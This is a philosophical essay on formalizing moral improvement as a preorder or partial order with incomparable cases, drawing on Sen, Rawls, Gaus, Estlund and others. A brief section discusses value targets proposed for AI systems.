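# Can moral improvement be formalized as a partial order with incomparable cases?

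## What a partial order of moral change is

Moral improvement is a change that leaves a person, a practice or a society morally better than before. Hardly anyone now doubts that ending slavery was an improvement, but whole societies are much harder to judge. Someone who is certain about slavery may have no idea whether the Netherlands is morally better overall today than it was in the sixteenth century. A partial order is a mathematical structure that can represent both cases, because it can rank some pairs of items and leave others unranked.

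Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), list ten developments that look like improvements, among them the great reduction of slavery, the spread of the rule of law and the fall in homicide since the Middle Ages. They call these judgments local. Even all ten together do not show that the world is morally better than it was, because matters may have got worse elsewhere or in other respects in the same societies. Some gains also bring losses, and there may be no way to determine which outweighs which. Musschenga and Meynen, in *Moral Progress* (2017), ask whether the world is a morally better place than a century ago and conclude that the question has no answer in that form. One must first choose a period, a part of the world, a component of morality (beliefs, motives, behaviour or institutions) and a set of criteria.

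### Target and order

On the target view, improvement means moving toward a specified end point, such as an ideal society or a final set of values. Buchanan and Powell suspect that most earlier writers on progress held this view, whether or not they believed that anyone could know the end point in advance. They think it is a mistake and prefer to speak of improvement relative to the status quo. This is a version of the ordering view, which treats improvement as a better-than relation that needs no end point. Musschenga and Meynen give the example of an athlete, who can keep improving even though there is no best possible performance.

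The target view still has defenders. In *On Progress*, an Oxford thesis, Wilkinson (2025) argues that a conception of progress without a goal is directionless and cannot distinguish improvement from arbitrary change. His goal may be provisional, replaced by a new one once a society reaches it. Federico Bina partly agrees. He holds that a theory of moral progress needs a justified standard for calling one state better than another, but not an ideal end state. Bina's position seems right. Wilkinson's argument shows that "better" must have some content, and a better-than relation has it because it specifies which state is better in every ranked pair.

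The views also differ mathematically. If improvement is measured as a single number, the distance from a target, then any two states can be compared. The ordering view allows some pairs to be incomparable. Research on AI alignment includes both views. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress as better performance against a fixed moral objective, while *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes to admit a value only if it is a demonstrable improvement on another.

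### The definitions

The relation ≽ compares states, each a description of a society at some time, and x ≽ y means "x is at least as good as y". Four properties of this relation matter.

- Reflexivity: every state is at least as good as itself.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- Antisymmetry: if x ≽ y and y ≽ x, then x and y are the same item.
- Completeness: for every pair, x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both).

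A preorder is a reflexive and transitive relation. A partial order is a preorder that is also antisymmetric. In the usual mathematical definitions, neither has to be complete, so some pairs can be unranked. *Measure of Morality* (2025), however, includes completeness in its definition of a preorder.

The other comparisons follow from "at least as good as" (≽). State x is strictly better than y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. The two are equally good when both hold. When neither holds, the pair is a gap. This definition doesn't explain why neither holds. Rival explanations include ignorance, incomparable values and what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls parity.

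The starting point is a preorder because two societies can be equally good. For example, two societies could be alike in every morally important way and differ only in that one holds its elections in spring and the other in autumn. Each is at least as good as the other, so antisymmetry would make them the same society. They are not, so the relation between societies is only a preorder. Grouping equally good societies into classes, and ranking the classes by their members, gives a partial order. Transitivity guarantees that the ranking is the same whichever members are compared. "A partial order of moral states" is shorthand for an order of these classes.

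Transitivity holds only when all the comparisons are made in the same respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Henrik Andersson (2023), in *Jumping the Hurdles of Moral Progress*, points out that A may be at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, in one respect, while C is at least as good as A in another. These comparisons involve two different relations, so they only appear to form a circle.

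A change from y to x is an improvement exactly when x ≻ y. The word "progress" implies more than this. Buchanan and Powell imagine that infectious disease had declined only because some natural event wiped out the microbes. They say the world would be morally better, but it would be strange to call the change moral progress, because no human capacity had any part in it. The order ranks the states before and after a change but doesn't represent what caused it.

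### Four states

Musschenga and Meynen mention the common complaint that modern society has brought more individual freedom and less solidarity. As a small example, suppose that freedom and solidarity are the only two standards that count. The numbers below show only how states rank on each standard, not how much they differ. One state is at least as good as another when it ranks at least as high on both.

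| State | Freedom | Solidarity | Better than |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | none |
| X | 2 | 1 | W |
| Y | 3 | 2 | W and X |
| Z | 1 | 3 | W |

Y has more freedom than Z but less solidarity, so Y and Z form a gap. X and Z form another. No state beats Y or Z, so both are maximal. But neither is at least as good as every other state, so the collection has no greatest item. Amartya Sen, in *Reason and Justice*, draws the same distinction between a maximal alternative and an optimal one (his word for greatest), and complains that writers on ethics often overlook it. The difference disappears in a complete ranking of finitely many states, because any state that no other state beats is at least as good as all the others.

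A gap differs from a tie. If two items are equally good, anything better than one must also be better than the other, but this need not hold if they are incomparable. In the example, Y is better than X but not better than Z, so X and Z cannot be equally good.

A society that goes from W to X and then to Z ends up better than it began, though its second step was no improvement. Musschenga and Meynen would count this as progress, because they hold that what matters in a progressive process is that the end is better than the beginning, and they allow lapses along the way. A reader looking for the ideal among the four states would find two candidates and no way to choose between them, but could still say with confidence that leaving W for any of the others was an improvement.

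We can't compare Y and Z by adding up their numbers, five points for Y against four for Z, because addition needs a common unit and ranks don't have one. Andersson makes the related point that we need a common unit to say how much progress there has been, but only an order to say that there has been some.

### Jamieson's remark and Egonsson's worry

In *Is There Progress in Morality?*, the philosopher Dale Jamieson (2002) works with what he calls the Naïve Conception, on which moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more prevalent. He adds in a footnote that a partial ordering can be enough to support claims of progress. We may know that A is better than B, be "clueless" about how C compares with either, and still claim that the move from B to A was progress.

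This is correct, and nearly trivial given the definitions. A missing comparison with C doesn't change whether A is better than B. But the footnote doesn't establish that the ranking itself is incomplete, because "clueless" describes ignorance, and the example would work equally well if a complete ranking existed and we could see only part of it. The footnote also doesn't indicate how many of the comparisons people care about are ranked.

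Egonsson (2018), in *Moral Progress*, an encyclopedia entry that Andersson quotes, warns that anyone who believes moral values can be incomparable will most likely "dismiss the possibility of a comprehensive judgment about progress in morality". This does not contradict Jamieson, since many local claims can be sound even if there is no overall verdict. But Egonsson's conclusion is too strong if he means every overall verdict. Incomparable values rule out such a verdict only when each state is better than the other on some value. In the example above, freedom and solidarity have no common measure, yet Y is better than W all things considered because it is better on both.

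In real history they often diverge. Musschenga and Meynen describe a government that relocates a people from the Amazon rain forest to mine gold or drill for oil. The country's welfare rises, but a unique way of life disappears. They also quote the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who thinks that we can sometimes add up the progressive and regressive respects of a change, but that at other times there is no common scale and no overall judgment is possible. So Egonsson's worry is best understood as a question about how often such cases occur. If the states before and after nearly every large historical change are incomparable, a partial order of moral states will be coherent but of little use.

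Andersson has two replies. First, if the later state is neither better than the earlier one nor equal to it, then there has been no progress, or it is indeterminate whether there has been any, and neither result is a problem for the concept of progress. Second, if we can't reach a verdict on freedom as a whole, we can ask about something narrower, such as personal freedom. The first reply seems sound, as long as we don't take "no progress" to mean that the two states are equally good. The second is open to Wilkinson's criticism of what he calls thin conceptions of progress. If progress only ever means more freedom or more equality, the idea of progress adds nothing to the ideas of freedom and equality. The narrower question may also have an answer, but it is a different question from the one Egonsson thought unanswerable.

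### Five tests

Bina asks four things of any theory of moral progress: a standard of evaluation, a theory of value that justifies the standard, tools for assessing whether a change meets it, and a descriptive account of how moral change happens. A formal order can express the standard but must take the other three from elsewhere. A formalization therefore has to pass five tests that are less demanding than those for a whole theory.

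A partial order of moral change must be consistent. Transitivity ensures that no chain of improvements leads back to where it began. The ethical principles behind the order must also be compatible with one another, and requiring completeness can make them incompatible. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) considers two modest principles for ranking worlds with infinitely many people. The first is that a world is better if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. The second is that the ranking of two worlds stays the same if people trade places in the same way in both. No complete ranking satisfies both principles, but some incomplete rankings do. The result depends on the infinite population, so it gives no such argument about ordinary societies, but it shows that completeness is a substantive requirement that can conflict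 with others.

If each state is at least as good as itself and no two different states can be compared, the relation is a valid partial order but ranks nothing. The order must therefore be more than consistent. It must also rank the clear cases, of which abolition is the usual first example. Buchanan and Powell count it against a theory of moral progress if the theory leaves out a recognised type of progress, which is a risk for theories with a single criterion. LSE's *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (2026) summarises Rafael Ruiz's argument that extending moral concern to more beings is one dimension of progress but too coarse to be the dominant theory of it.

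The order should leave two cases unranked only when there is a reason to. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations* describes a ranking that badly fails this requirement. In it, everyone is either well off or badly off, and one world is at least as good as another only if everyone who is well off in the second is also well off in the first. The ranking therefore cannot place a world where a million people are well off above a world where only one person is, if that person is not among the million. Few people would find those two worlds hard to compare. Leaving Y and Z in the table unranked is easier to defend, but anyone who does so must still explain why no rate of exchange between freedom and solidarity is justified.

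Fourth, the order must allow for the possibility that the present ranks below the past. Jamieson's index of moral progress includes the abolition of war and slavery, the extension of liberty and respect for animals and nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* observes that hierarchical and warrior cultures come out as backward by such an index, and Jamieson concedes that the charge of ethnocentrism is hard to answer. The ranking depends heavily on the choice of standards. Jamieson remarks that if equality were the only criterion, we might think the whole of history since the hunter-gatherers has been a decline.

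This test is in some tension with the demand to rank the clear cases, because people of the present decide which cases are clear. The critical theorist Rahel Jaeggi would rather not list positive instances of progress at all, for fear of repeating colonial habits of thought. Hanno Sauer's *Trust the Process* (2025) replies that identifying them is not inherently objectionable. Sauer must be right for the purpose of testing an order, since we can't check an order without some agreed cases. Any particular list may still be biased.

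Finally, the order should guide choice. Andersson notes that gaps are a far bigger problem for theories of rational choice than for judgments about the past, where we can decline to give a verdict. Someone who lives in state W has good reason to leave it, but the order gives no reason to choose Y over Z. Kitcher is untroubled by this and thinks we can know how to go on from where we are without settling whether civilisation was an advance on what came before. That is plausible when some available next step is better on every count. It is less plausible for the government with gold under its rain forest, which will lose something that matters whatever it decides.

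## Can we rank changes without knowing the ideal?

Among the four states ranked by freedom and solidarity, none was best, but every move out of W was an improvement. Amartya Sen similarly argues that we can know one real society is more just than another without knowing what a perfectly just society would be like. His main opponent is the American philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) sets out principles for a fully just society.

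In *The idea of justice*, Sen traces the disagreement back to the Enlightenment. Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant looked for perfectly just institutions, and Rawls continued their work. Adam Smith, Condorcet, Mary Wollstonecraft and Marx had very different ideas of justice, but all compared societies that existed or could feasibly exist. Sen sides with the second group for two reasons. People may not agree on what perfect justice is, even when they reason impartially. And someone choosing between two available policies needs a comparison of those two, which a description of an unavailable perfect arrangement doesn't provide.

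Sen illustrates the first complaint with three children who quarrel over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. A utilitarian will lean towards Anne, an egalitarian towards Bob and a libertarian towards Carla. Sen thinks we may be unable to choose among their arguments without being arbitrary. Riley, in *Against Sen Against Rawls on Justice*, replies that this pluralism would also undermine Sen's own approach. If justice itself supports conflicting answers, there may be no grounds for even rough comparisons.

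Riley's conclusion is too strong, because pluralism can still rank allocations when its principles don't conflict. Suppose there is a fourth child, who can't play the flute, didn't help make it, and has as many toys as Anne and Carla. Giving the flute to Anne is at least as good as giving it to this child on all three principles, and better on one. The same goes for Bob and Carla. The principles conflict over which of those three should get the flute, so there is no best allocation, but giving it to any of them is better than giving it to the fourth child.

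### Mountains, paintings and wine

In *The Idea of Justice*, a lecture he gave before finishing the book of the same name, Sen (2008) compares two versions of the United States. One is the country as it then was, with more than 40 million people lacking medical insurance. The other has solved that problem but still has all the rest. Neither is perfectly just, so a theory that only sorts societies into "just" and "not just" can't distinguish between them. Sen adds that such a theory would not have helped Smith, Condorcet or Wollstonecraft argue for abolishing slavery unless they had also taken on every other injustice of the eighteenth century.

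Sen claims that an ideal is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing two states that fall short of it. To show that it isn't necessary, he notes that we can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing the height of Everest, and that we can argue for a Picasso over a Dalí without identifying the perfect picture.

Knowing the ideal isn't enough to rank other states either, because a state that resembles the ideal more closely can still be worse. Sen imagines someone who prefers red wine to white and would rather drink either than a mixture of the two. The mixture is more like red wine than white wine is, but it is the worst of the three.

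Societies can also depart from an ideal in several respects at once. One may fall short on equality of opportunity and another on the distribution of income. A description of a society with neither fault doesn't tell us which fault is worse. *Sen's Modest Justice* (Stemplowska 2014) gives a similar example. Suppose perfect justice requires a world state. That doesn't settle whether Brazil or Slovakia should have a seat on the UN Security Council. Even if we knew which would do more to bring about a world state, we would still need to know whether reaching it quickly matters more than everything else.

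This is a serious problem for anyone who measures improvement as distance from a target, because such a measure ranks every pair of changes but can rank them wrongly.

### Progress from and progress to

The philosopher Philip Kitcher draws a parallel distinction in "Social Progress" (2017) between progress *to* a goal, like a traveller's progress towards a city, and progress *from* a present condition, which means improving on it. Engineers make the second kind of progress when they fix faults in existing telephones, which they can do without any conception of a perfect telephone. Kitcher calls this pragmatic progress and thinks we should understand social progress in the same way, as solving problems. He wants a local concept of progress that lets us say a society has advanced on its own recent past without having to rank all societies against one another.

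A partial order suits this purpose because it can rank nearby conditions and leave distant ones unranked. But it must also be transitive, and counting every solved problem as an improvement can conflict with that. A country might escape an oppressive government by weakening the state, then suffer from disorder and strengthen the state again. Each change removes the most pressing problem of the time, but together they return the country to where it started. If both changes counted as improvements, transitivity would make the country's original condition better than itself. Progress "from" therefore requires comparing whole conditions, including the problems that a solution brings back.

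### Do comparisons need principles?

Sen's critics mostly accept his examples but deny that the examples make theories of perfect justice unnecessary. Boot (2011), in *The Aim of a Theory of Justice*, points out that we can't compare mountains without choosing a criterion. Everest ranks first by height, and Mont Blanc ranks above the Matterhorn. K2 might rank first by difficulty of climbing, and the Matterhorn might rank above Mont Blanc. In each case, the same criterion determines both the top mountain and the order of the others.

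Boot thinks justice works the same way. A theory like Rawls's supplies several criteria and an order of priority among them. We can use these to derive both a description of the perfectly just society and comparisons between imperfect ones. Sen may be right that the description doesn't yield the comparisons, but it doesn't follow that the theory can't.

Rawls's principles rank some imperfect societies. Equal basic liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, and then the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Riley applies these principles to three imagined societies. The first excludes an ethnic group from political life and is corrupt and very unequal. The second protects the basic liberties, but its worst-off members are poorer than they need to be. The third protects the same liberties and does better for its worst-off.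 A follower of Rawls will rank the third highest and the first lowest. Riley adds that someone without the theory might not know how to rank the second and third.

Valentini goes further in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, arguing that we need no theory at all, let alone a theory of perfect justice, to know that arbitrary arrest makes a society worse, other things being equal. We do need a theory for harder questions, such as whether arbitrary arrests are a worse injustice than leaving some people destitute, or how a country that keeps the death penalty compares with one that has abolished it but suffers far more serious crime.

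Boot and Valentini are right that comparisons need standards, and that a list of obvious injustices won't settle the hard cases. Sen's claim that perfect and comparative justice are "analytically disjoined" is therefore too strong, since the same standards can serve both. But the ordering view still holds up against this point, because it requires standards and not an end point. In Riley's example, we can rank using the principles without describing a perfect society. Some standards also let us rank pairs without defining an ideal at all. We can compare heights, for example, although there is no such thing as being perfectly tall. Similarly, the three principles in the flute example together rank the fourth child's claim below each of the others without picking a winner.

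The critics can still say that a theory with priorities will leave fewer gaps. Boot imagines three parties who have to rank three societies: one that gives most attention to need, one that favours utility and one that favours liberty.

| Party | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Need | Utility | Liberty |
| B | Liberty | Need | Utility |
| C | Utility | Liberty | Need |

Two of the three parties put need above utility, two put utility above liberty, and two put liberty above need, so majority voting produces a cycle. Sen instead keeps only the comparisons on which everyone agrees, which avoids the cycle. But here the parties agree on no pair, so all three societies remain unranked. Rawls's priorities would rank them, but at least two of the parties would have to accept that their own ranking was mistaken.

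Boot concedes that some conflicting demands of justice may have no determinate ranking, in which case neither perfect nor comparative justice would give an answer. Valentini likewise admits that Rawls doesn't say how to trade violations of different basic liberties against each other. A theory of justice can reduce the gaps in the ranking but may not remove them all.

### Climbing to the wrong peak

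A. John Simmons objects in "Ideal and Nonideal Theory" (2010) that a society might make perfect comparisons and still not know which way to go. If more just societies are pictured as higher peaks, he grants that we can often tell which of two lower peaks is higher without mentioning the highest. But if we always climb the higher of the nearby peaks, we may never reach the highest one, and may even be moving away from it.

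Gerald Gaus develops the problem in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictures possible social arrangements as a landscape in which similar ones lie close together and height represents justice. Suppose seven arrangements lie in a row and a society can move only to a neighbouring one.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

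A society that starts at B and takes only improving steps will move to C and stop, because B and D both score lower than C. To reach G, the best arrangement, it would first have to get worse by moving through D and E. As in the wine example, an arrangement closer to the ideal can be worse than one farther away. E is only two steps from G but has the lowest score, while C is four steps away and scores twice as high as E.

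The order already ranks G above C, so the society at C doesn't need an ideal to compare them. It stays at C because it takes only improving steps or doesn't know what lies beyond D. If it could jump straight to G, comparing the two arrangements would be enough. If it can't, knowing that G is the best arrangement in the whole row adds little to knowing that G is better than C. Either fact is a reason to consider the crossing, but the society would still have to judge whether reaching G justifies the losses along the way.

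To decide that, the society has to compare whole histories. Suppose the scores measure amounts of justice that we can add up, and each arrangement lasts one generation. Staying at C for four generations gives a total of 24. Crossing through D, E and F to G gives 5 + 3 + 7 + 9, which is also 24. If G then lasts, the crossing has the higher total from the fifth generation on. We can't do this calculation if we know only how the arrangements rank. If we compare the histories one generation at a time, the crossing is worse than staying at C for two generations and better after that, so the two histories are incomparable unless we can weigh one generation's losses against another's gains.

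Some real cases have this structure. Stemplowska describes a society that becomes more just under an acceptable dictator. If lasting justice needs a strong democratic culture, and the dictatorship makes such a culture harder to build, accepting the dictator may be a mistake even though the immediate change is an improvement. She concludes that it would be reckless to ignore where reforms might lead, but she doesn't want to postpone every reform until we know the ideal. That seems right. The example gives us reason to ask which later states a reform will make possible or rule out, and we can do that without knowing which state is best.

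Gaus himself does not advocate pursuing the ideal. If the landscape rises smoothly to a single peak, we can reach it through successive improvements without knowing where it is. If the landscape is so rugged that we can infer nothing about one arrangement from its neighbours, knowing the ideal won't help us reach it. An ideal could help only between these extremes, and even there we know far less about distant societies than about those near our own, so the 9 in the row of seven is the number we have least reason to trust. We may then have to choose between a fairly certain local improvement and a risky attempt to reach an ideal we have probably misdescribed.

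### Two targets for AI

One of the best-known proposals for what AI systems should aim at comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Nobody has to describe the result in advance, because the AI is supposed to work it out.

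"Coherent" means that the AI should act on these extrapolated wishes only where they converge. Yudkowsky also asks for much more agreement before the AI takes a positive action than before it warns people against a mistake.

We don't know whether our wishes would converge. The supporters of Anne, Bob and Carla might still disagree after learning everything relevant, as Sen's argument suggests. In that case there is no common target for the flute, and the proposal doesn't settle who should get it. The proposal is therefore less of a pure target view than it first appears, since it leaves cases undecided where people diverge, much as a partial order leaves some pairs unranked. But until someone can carry out the extrapolation, we can't use it to rank changes or judge whether a particular reform was an improvement.

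*Bounded Morality* proposes a more exact target, a fixed moral objective that gives each course of action a value based on all its future effects. An ideal reasoner with unlimited resources would choose the action with the highest value. Real reasoners can't always do this, because they must limit how many people and relationships they consider and how far ahead they look. The value they lose as a result is their regret. Moral progress means lowering expected regret while the budget for reasoning and the range of situations stay the same. Because expected regret is a single number, any two strategies with the same budget can be compared.

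In one worked example, a social network has two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects the two groups. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or sanction the connector as well. Over two steps, the broader sanction scores better (−0.088 against −0.297) because it quickly cuts the moderates off from the extremists. But it also causes resentment, which spreads through the connector to everyone else, so over an unlimited future it scores worse (−0.955 against −0.634). A moderator who looks only two steps ahead therefore wrongly chooses the broader sanction, with a regret of about 0.32.

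This looks like a clear case of progress that depends on an ideal, since the definition of regret mentions the best possible action. But the ideal drops out when we compare two strategies. Let M(a) be the value of action a, let a* be the best action, and let a₁ and a₂ be the actions that two strategies choose. The difference between their regrets is

[M(a*) − M(a₁)] − [M(a*) − M(a₂)] = M(a₂) − M(a₁).

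When we compare how far two strategies fall short of the best action, the value of that action cancels out, even when we average over many situations. So we can tell which strategy is better without knowing what the ideal reasoner would do. We still need the objective M, which is Boot's point about standards. We need the value of the best action only to measure how much room for improvement remains.

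*Bounded Morality* keeps the objective fixed. It takes no position on which moral values are correct, and its definition covers only progress in serving the values we start with. If a society comes to value something new, we can't use the definition to judge whether that change was an improvement. An order of moral states could rank the society before and after the change, but only if its standard didn't simply come from the society's old values or its new ones.

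### What we lose without an ideal

Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, agrees with Sen that comparisons are enough for choosing, provided they are rich enough. A bare ranking is too thin, because it can show that slavery is worse than wage discrimination but not that it is much worse. With only a ranking, we also can't use probabilities to decide whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose the society at C thinks an attempt to reach G will either succeed or leave it stuck at E. If the scores measure real differences, the attempt breaks even with a one-half chance of success, because half of 9 plus half of 3 is 6, C's score. But if they show only rank, we could just as well give E a score of 1, and the break-even chance would rise to five-eighths. To choose sensibly under risk, we need to know at least roughly how large the differences are.

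Rough information about differences still doesn't give us a line between just and unjust. Estlund argues that without such a line the sentence "slavery is unjust" has no meaning. He rejects the idea that "unjust" works like "tall", which we apply to a building by comparing it with others, because slavery would be unjust even if most people were slaves.

This is a real loss, but we don't need an ideal to make up for it. Estlund himself distinguishes a ceiling, such as perfect purity, from a threshold, such as the point between being in debt and having positive wealth. That threshold is clear even though there is no greatest possible wealth. We can add a threshold to a partial order by marking some states as acceptable, provided that anything at least as good as an acceptable state is also acceptable. In the freedom and solidarity example, we could mark Y and Z as acceptable and W and X as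 not, while leaving Y and Z unranked against each other. The order doesn't determine where the threshold lies, so we need further moral judgment to set it.

Estlund also thinks a purely comparative method ignores evidence. Many of our firmest convictions, such as "slavery is unjust", aren't comparisons, so a theory built only from comparisons can't use them. The ideal also isn't always harder to know than the comparisons. Perfect equality among three people is easy to recognise, but it's far from obvious whether holdings of 100, 90 and 10 are more equal than holdings of 100, 20 and 10. So Sen's doubts about agreeing on an ideal don't show that agreeing on comparisons will be easier. It is sensible to use both kinds of judgment when building an order, and to treat both as open to correction.

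A ceiling, unlike a threshold, would mark the point where no further improvement is possible. Valentini observes that if justice has a point of completion, we should want to know where it is, so that we can stop reforming and start preserving what we have. We can use an order alone to show that no known alternative is better than the present. To show that nothing better is possible, we would need the order to cover every possible state, and nobody has a complete list of possible states.

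Estlund gives purity as an example of a comparison that depends on an ideal. To say that one sample of water is purer than another is to say that it is closer to perfectly pure. If moral improvement were like purity, the target view would be correct, and we could not understand "better" without understanding "best". Moral improvement seems more like height in this respect, because we understand that a country is better for giving 40 million people medical insurance, and people who disagree about the perfect society can agree on that. We can therefore use an order to identify a change as an improvement without referring to an ideal, but we can't use it to determine how far we have come, how far there is to go, or whether a loss now is worth a gain later.

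## What is being compared, and by what standard

An order requires a set of things to rank and a standard for ranking them, but it does not require an ideal. The choice of set and standard affects which changes count as improvements.

### What can improve

Suppose children in some country work in textile mills. Public opinion turns against the practice, and parliament makes it illegal to employ a child. Inspectors enforce the law in the mills but rarely visit the quarries, so most of the children go to work there instead, for less pay and with more injuries.

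| What we compare | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral beliefs | Child labour is acceptable | Child labour is wrong | Better |
| Institutions | The law lets mills employ children | The law forbids all child labour | Better |
| Conduct | Mill owners employ children openly | Quarry owners employ them illegally | Unclear |
| State of the world | Children work in mills | Most work in quarries, and more get hurt | Worse |

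These verdicts are consistent because they come from different relations. Let L(w) be the law in force in state w. We can rank w at least as high as v whenever L(w) is at least as good a law as L(v). This gives a preorder of whole states, but any two states with the same law rank as equally good, however differently people live in them. The country has improved on this relation, but it has got worse if we rank the same two states by how the children fare.

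*On Locating Value in Making Moral Progress* (Rønnow-Rasmussen 2016) gives an example of progress in a law. From 1934 to 1976, Sweden had a eugenic law under which the state forcibly sterilised an estimated 21,000 people. On this view, Sweden made moral progress by abolishing it, even if nobody involved had become a better person and regardless of the effects. Rønnow-Rasmussen calls this the backward-looking sense of progress, in which the value lies in the thing that changed, and distinguishes it from the forward-looking sense, in which the value lies in what the change brings about.

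Sometimes a gain in one sense requires a loss in the other. Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines a man who tells jokes about a certain group and realises that the jokes rest on prejudice only after repeatedly seeing how much they hurt people. His insight is a moral gain, but he couldn't have reached it in this way without hurting anyone.

Philosophers disagree about which of these things count as moral progress. Christoph Lumer (2025), in *Moral Progress – Criteria and Examples*, includes better ethical theory, better moral practice and a better world. He even counts the end of the Little Ice Age, because it ended the crop failures that the cold had caused. Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, restricts the term to what moral agents accomplish, and so excludes purely theoretical advances and improvements that have nothing to do with agents. Buchanan and Powell discuss an intermediate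 case, the Roman emperor Caracalla's edict of 212, which extended citizenship to all free men in the empire. Some historians think he only wanted more taxes and soldiers. If so, Buchanan and Powell would call the edict moral progress but not progress "in the robust sense", which requires people to use or improve their moral capacities.

Lumer replies that when we decide whether to keep an institution, we care about what it does, not why its founder introduced it. That is right for decisions about institutions, but motives still matter if we want to know whether people have become better. We can build an order without settling the meaning of "progress", as long as we say whether it ranks states of the world or moral capacities. The edict is an improvement in the state of the world whatever Caracalla wanted, but it may not be an improvement in moral capacities.

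An order of states can't represent the possibility that a change has value apart from its result. In another of Rønnow-Rasmussen's examples, somebody secretly alters the brain of a racist named Geert, who then sincerely renounces his views. Rønnow-Rasmussen is inclined to say that the world, at least, has made moral progress, partly because the change corrects an error, and suggests that value can lie in the change itself as well as in its result. Someone who accepts this will sometimes want to distinguish between two histories that end in the same state, so they would have to rank histories instead of states.

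### In what respect, and compared with what

The philosopher Egonsson offers the schema "x has made progress regarding y in relation to z" for claims about progress. Sauer adopts it in *Moral Teleology* (2023) and gives the example that US society has become less racist over the past 50 years. Here x is US society, y is racism, and z is the comparison between now and 50 years ago. In preorder notation, the claim is (US, now) ≻ (US, 50 years ago), where ≻ means "better with respect to racism".

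The y in the schema is Chang's covering consideration. She holds that every comparison needs one, so the claim that one thing is better than another is incomplete until we know in what respect.

Even a claim that fills all three places can be ambiguous. US society may have become less racist because Americans adopted better norms, or because they started following norms they already professed. Sauer suspects the second is far more common. An order of norms would register only the adoption of better norms, while an order of conduct could register both changes.

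A covering consideration doesn't guarantee that we can compare two things. Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose comment Rønnow-Rasmussen reports, points out that two items may be comparable with respect to one value and incomparable with respect to another. Two hospitals may be easy to compare by cost and impossible to compare by quality of care, if one is better at surgery and the other at looking after the dying. "Moral goodness" is also a very broad covering consideration, and we can agree to compare two things by it without knowing how to make the comparison.

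The z in the schema can also be a comparison between two societies. Someone might say that Sweden has made more moral progress than North Korea over the last forty years, which compares the change in each country. As Rønnow-Rasmussen notes, it doesn't follow that Sweden is now the better country, because a country that starts far behind can improve more and still be behind. It would also be odd to credit Sweden with progress if it had stayed the same while North Korea got worse.

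An order of states can settle some of these comparisons between changes. If one society started at or below another's starting point and ended at or above its endpoint, it improved at least as much. In the freedom and solidarity example, going from W to Y is a larger improvement than going from X to Y, because X is better than W. But we can't use the order to determine whether going from W to Y is a larger improvement than going from W to Z, because Y and Z are unranked. We would need a measure of how much better each is than W.

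### Better states of affairs

Jamieson's Naïve Conception defines moral progress as a better state of affairs or more right acts. Either can happen without the other. For example, people might keep their promises more often in a year when drought leaves them all hungry. Sauer accepts the definition as an account of what "moral progress" means, but says it does little more than explain the name. The definition doesn't specify which states of affairs are better.

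Several principles can rank a pair when they agree, as in the flute example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore goes too far when it objects that the definition works only with a single fixed principle of right action or a stable set of virtues, and so is ruled out by the plurality of values.

Ruth Macklin gave the definition more content in "Moral Progress" (1977), with two principles that Sauer quotes. The principle of humaneness is that one society is more progressed than another if its laws, customs and institutions show more sensitivity to suffering. The principle of humanity is that it is more progressed if they show more recognition of people's dignity, autonomy and worth.

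Taken literally, the two principles can contradict each other. Suppose society A forces addicts into treatment and greatly reduces their suffering, while society B lets them refuse. A is more humane and B shows more respect for autonomy, so each would be more progressed than the other. We can avoid the contradiction by reading each principle as comparing societies in one respect only. A society is then better overall if it does at least as well on both principles and better on at least one. This ranks a society that abolishes torture above one that keeps it, other things being equal, but leaves A and B unranked relative to each other.

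Sauer objects that Macklin presents moral claims as conceptual analysis. Someone who denied that reducing suffering is progress would be making a moral mistake, not misusing a word. He is right, but that is no reason to leave her principles out of an order, because ranking anything requires moral claims, not just an analysis of the word "progress".

Lumer holds that only the well-being of individuals matters morally for its own sake, with extra weight for those who are worse off. Suppose we give this extra weight by adding up the square roots of people's levels of well-being. In one state, two people have levels of 25 and 1, which gives 5 + 1 = 6. In another they have 16 and 9, which gives 4 + 3 = 7. The second state is better, although its plain total is lower (25 against 26). Every state gets a number, so in principle we can compare any two. But the ranking depends on the weights, and Lumer's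 general standard doesn't tell us to use square roots. If we gave no extra weight to the worse off, the first state would be better.

Jeremy Evans, whose proposal Sauer discusses, uses the welfare of a population only as a proxy for moral progress. He argues that welfare usually rises with cooperation, autonomy and political participation. The proxy is useful for measurement, but it is least reliable when welfare doesn't change in step with the other three. If a dictator makes people richer and takes away their vote, rising welfare doesn't show that the country is morally better. Evidence about the past is also limited because, as Sauer points out, we can't survey the dead, and most of those who left a record were wealthy.

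### Good and good for

Lumer builds what is good overall out of what is good for individuals. Rønnow-Rasmussen considers what happens if neither kind of good can be fully understood in terms of the other. You could spend your salary on an expensive hobby, which would be good for you, or give some of it to charity, which would be good but not necessarily good for you. Charity is better with respect to moral progress, and the hobby is better with respect to your enjoyment. You want to know which to choose without favouring either point of view in advance, but each covering consideration favours one of those points of view.

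Chang calls this the normative irreducibility of two kinds of good and denies that it is a case of incomparability. Rønnow-Rasmussen concedes that the disagreement may be verbal. There may also be a neutral covering consideration after all, such as importance, since what is good for you isn't always more important to you than what is good.

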